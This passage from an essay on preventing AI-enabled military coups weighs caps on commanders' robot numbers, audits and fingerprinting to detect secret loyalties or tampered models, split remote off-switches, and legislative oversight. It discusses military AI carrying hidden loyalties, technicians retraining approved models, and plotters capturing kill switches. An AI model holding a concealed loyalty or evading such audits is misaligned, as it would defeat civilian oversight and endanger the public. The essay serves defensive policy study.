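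A cap could give up some of the advantages of automation. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez says that swarms could attack from several directions at once and react faster than people can coordinate, and ten officers with separate groups might lose some of that speed. But large headquarters are easy targets, and experts cited by Breaking Defense (2024) think armies should use AI to help junior commanders act on their own initiative. A force with ten commanders can also keep fighting if one is killed. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biggest AI Companies Seem Terrifyingly Bad at Security*, the retired general David Petraeus and Curtis Buzzard want the opposite of a cap and say the United States' new autonomous warfare command needs broad authority from Congress.

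The cap would also have to account for where the machines are. A commander with 5 per cent of a large country's robots might be harmless if they were spread along a border, but not if they were all in the capital. A limit on armed machines near the legislature could therefore matter more than a national limit, and it would barely reduce the country's ability to fight a foreign war.

Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties and tampering. Davidson and colleagues want them to see a model's training data, the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and keeping copies in several safe places. Regular checks against the fingerprint could reveal that a technician had retrained a military AI after the army approved it, but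 would not reveal a loyalty that was already present when the auditors took the fingerprint.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, as The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* notes. An audit to prevent coups would also have to look for machines that work properly but obey the wrong person. If an enemy changed its jamming methods, the army might need new software within days, so auditors would have to work quickly or let emergency updates through and examine them afterwards. The auditors would also need protection from dismissal by the supplier or the president.

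"AI-Enabled Coups" also recommends an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch could stop machines with a secret loyalty, but a plotter who captured it could shut down the government's defenders. Each part of the force would therefore need its own switch, controlled by a different person.

Of the four, only oversight by the legislature is aimed mainly at the president and his ministers. Davidson and colleagues want lawmakers from all major parties to receive information about military AI, so that the president's allies cannot keep it to themselves. An American law of December 2024 requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year from 2025 to 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. An annual report might show lawmakers that one commander was accumulating too many machines.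 It couldn't help them on the night of a coup, when they would need an immediate warning or a share in the decision. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, although false alarms could soon make those people ignore the warnings.

They also see a danger in giving too much power to the body that checks the robots. If robots obeyed a committee's interpretation of the law, the committee could stage a coup itself. One way to avoid this would be to let a court or legislature stop a robot force but never direct it. Lawmakers who abused that power could leave the country undefended, so the power to stop the force might apply only to operations at home.

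### Why leaders resist being checked

Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity of command and containment, because both protect their control of the force from hackers, rebels and faulty machines. They often resist soundness of command because it limits their own actions, but it usually needs their agreement.

A president would welcome a rule that no general could command more than a tenth of the robots, since it would protect him from a coup. If the same rule applied to him, he could not use the whole force without someone else's consent. If the decision were his alone, he would probably adopt the rule but exempt his own office.

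The people who have to use weapon locks can resist them, even when the locks protect a commander's control. Britain's Royal Navy opposed coded locks on its nuclear weapons, arguing that nobody should suspect its officers of defying orders. The locks would have delayed those officers and mainly benefited the government.

Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders will accept limits on themselves while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. A president who may lose the next election has reason to fear a successor with an obedient robot army, so he could agree to rules that bind them both. This argument hardly applies in China, where Xi has no expected successor to fear. It is also less persuasive once a leader has the machines and can see what he could do with them.

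Lawmakers can also use funding to overcome resistance. The Pentagon wants Congress to pay for tens of billions of dollars' worth of drones and to grant its new command special powers. Congress could refuse unless a second person, whom the president cannot dismiss, must approve the domestic use of armed robots. The president might accept this more readily than a rule covering every operation, because it would not restrict him in a foreign war.

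Officers and police chiefs might want such a rule for their own protection. The Seoul police chief received ten years in prison for his part in Yoon's self-coup. If the law had required a second signature before police could close the Assembly, he could have refused to act without it, rather than having to decide alone whether martial law was legal.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) recommends that AI safety advocates focus on the risks that badly controlled military AI already poses. He doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force, and thinks officials will dismiss such scenarios but listen to warnings about nearer dangers. Many safeguards would help with both kinds of risk. An official who doesn't believe in robot coups may still want to prevent a hacked update from disabling every drone at once. This argument works well for containment and audits,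 but less well for a check on the president, because the risk of hacking is no reason to limit the president's lawful authority.

A future leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think they would still help, because some people might attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard would also take time and could alert others. They add that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a government can try to replace the supplier, as the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic shows.

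Recent American policy has done more for integrity of command than for soundness. In a June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to make military AI reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. The update he ordered to the directive on autonomous weapons is meant to ensure that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A machine built to that standard should reject a forged order. The Pentagon's wording of the rule will determine whether the machine should also reject a genuine but illegal order from the president, and the memorandum's emphasis on control could favour obedience.

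International commitments have focused on keeping people in charge of machines, without settling how many people must agree. War on the Rocks reports that in November 2024 China joined the United States in publicly accepting that people must stay in charge of nuclear arms, a principle that a single person is enough to satisfy. The United States has not rescinded its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but the declaration is not legally binding. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, so negotiations to limit robot forces would begin when even these arsenals, which inspectors can count, are no longer under agreed limits.
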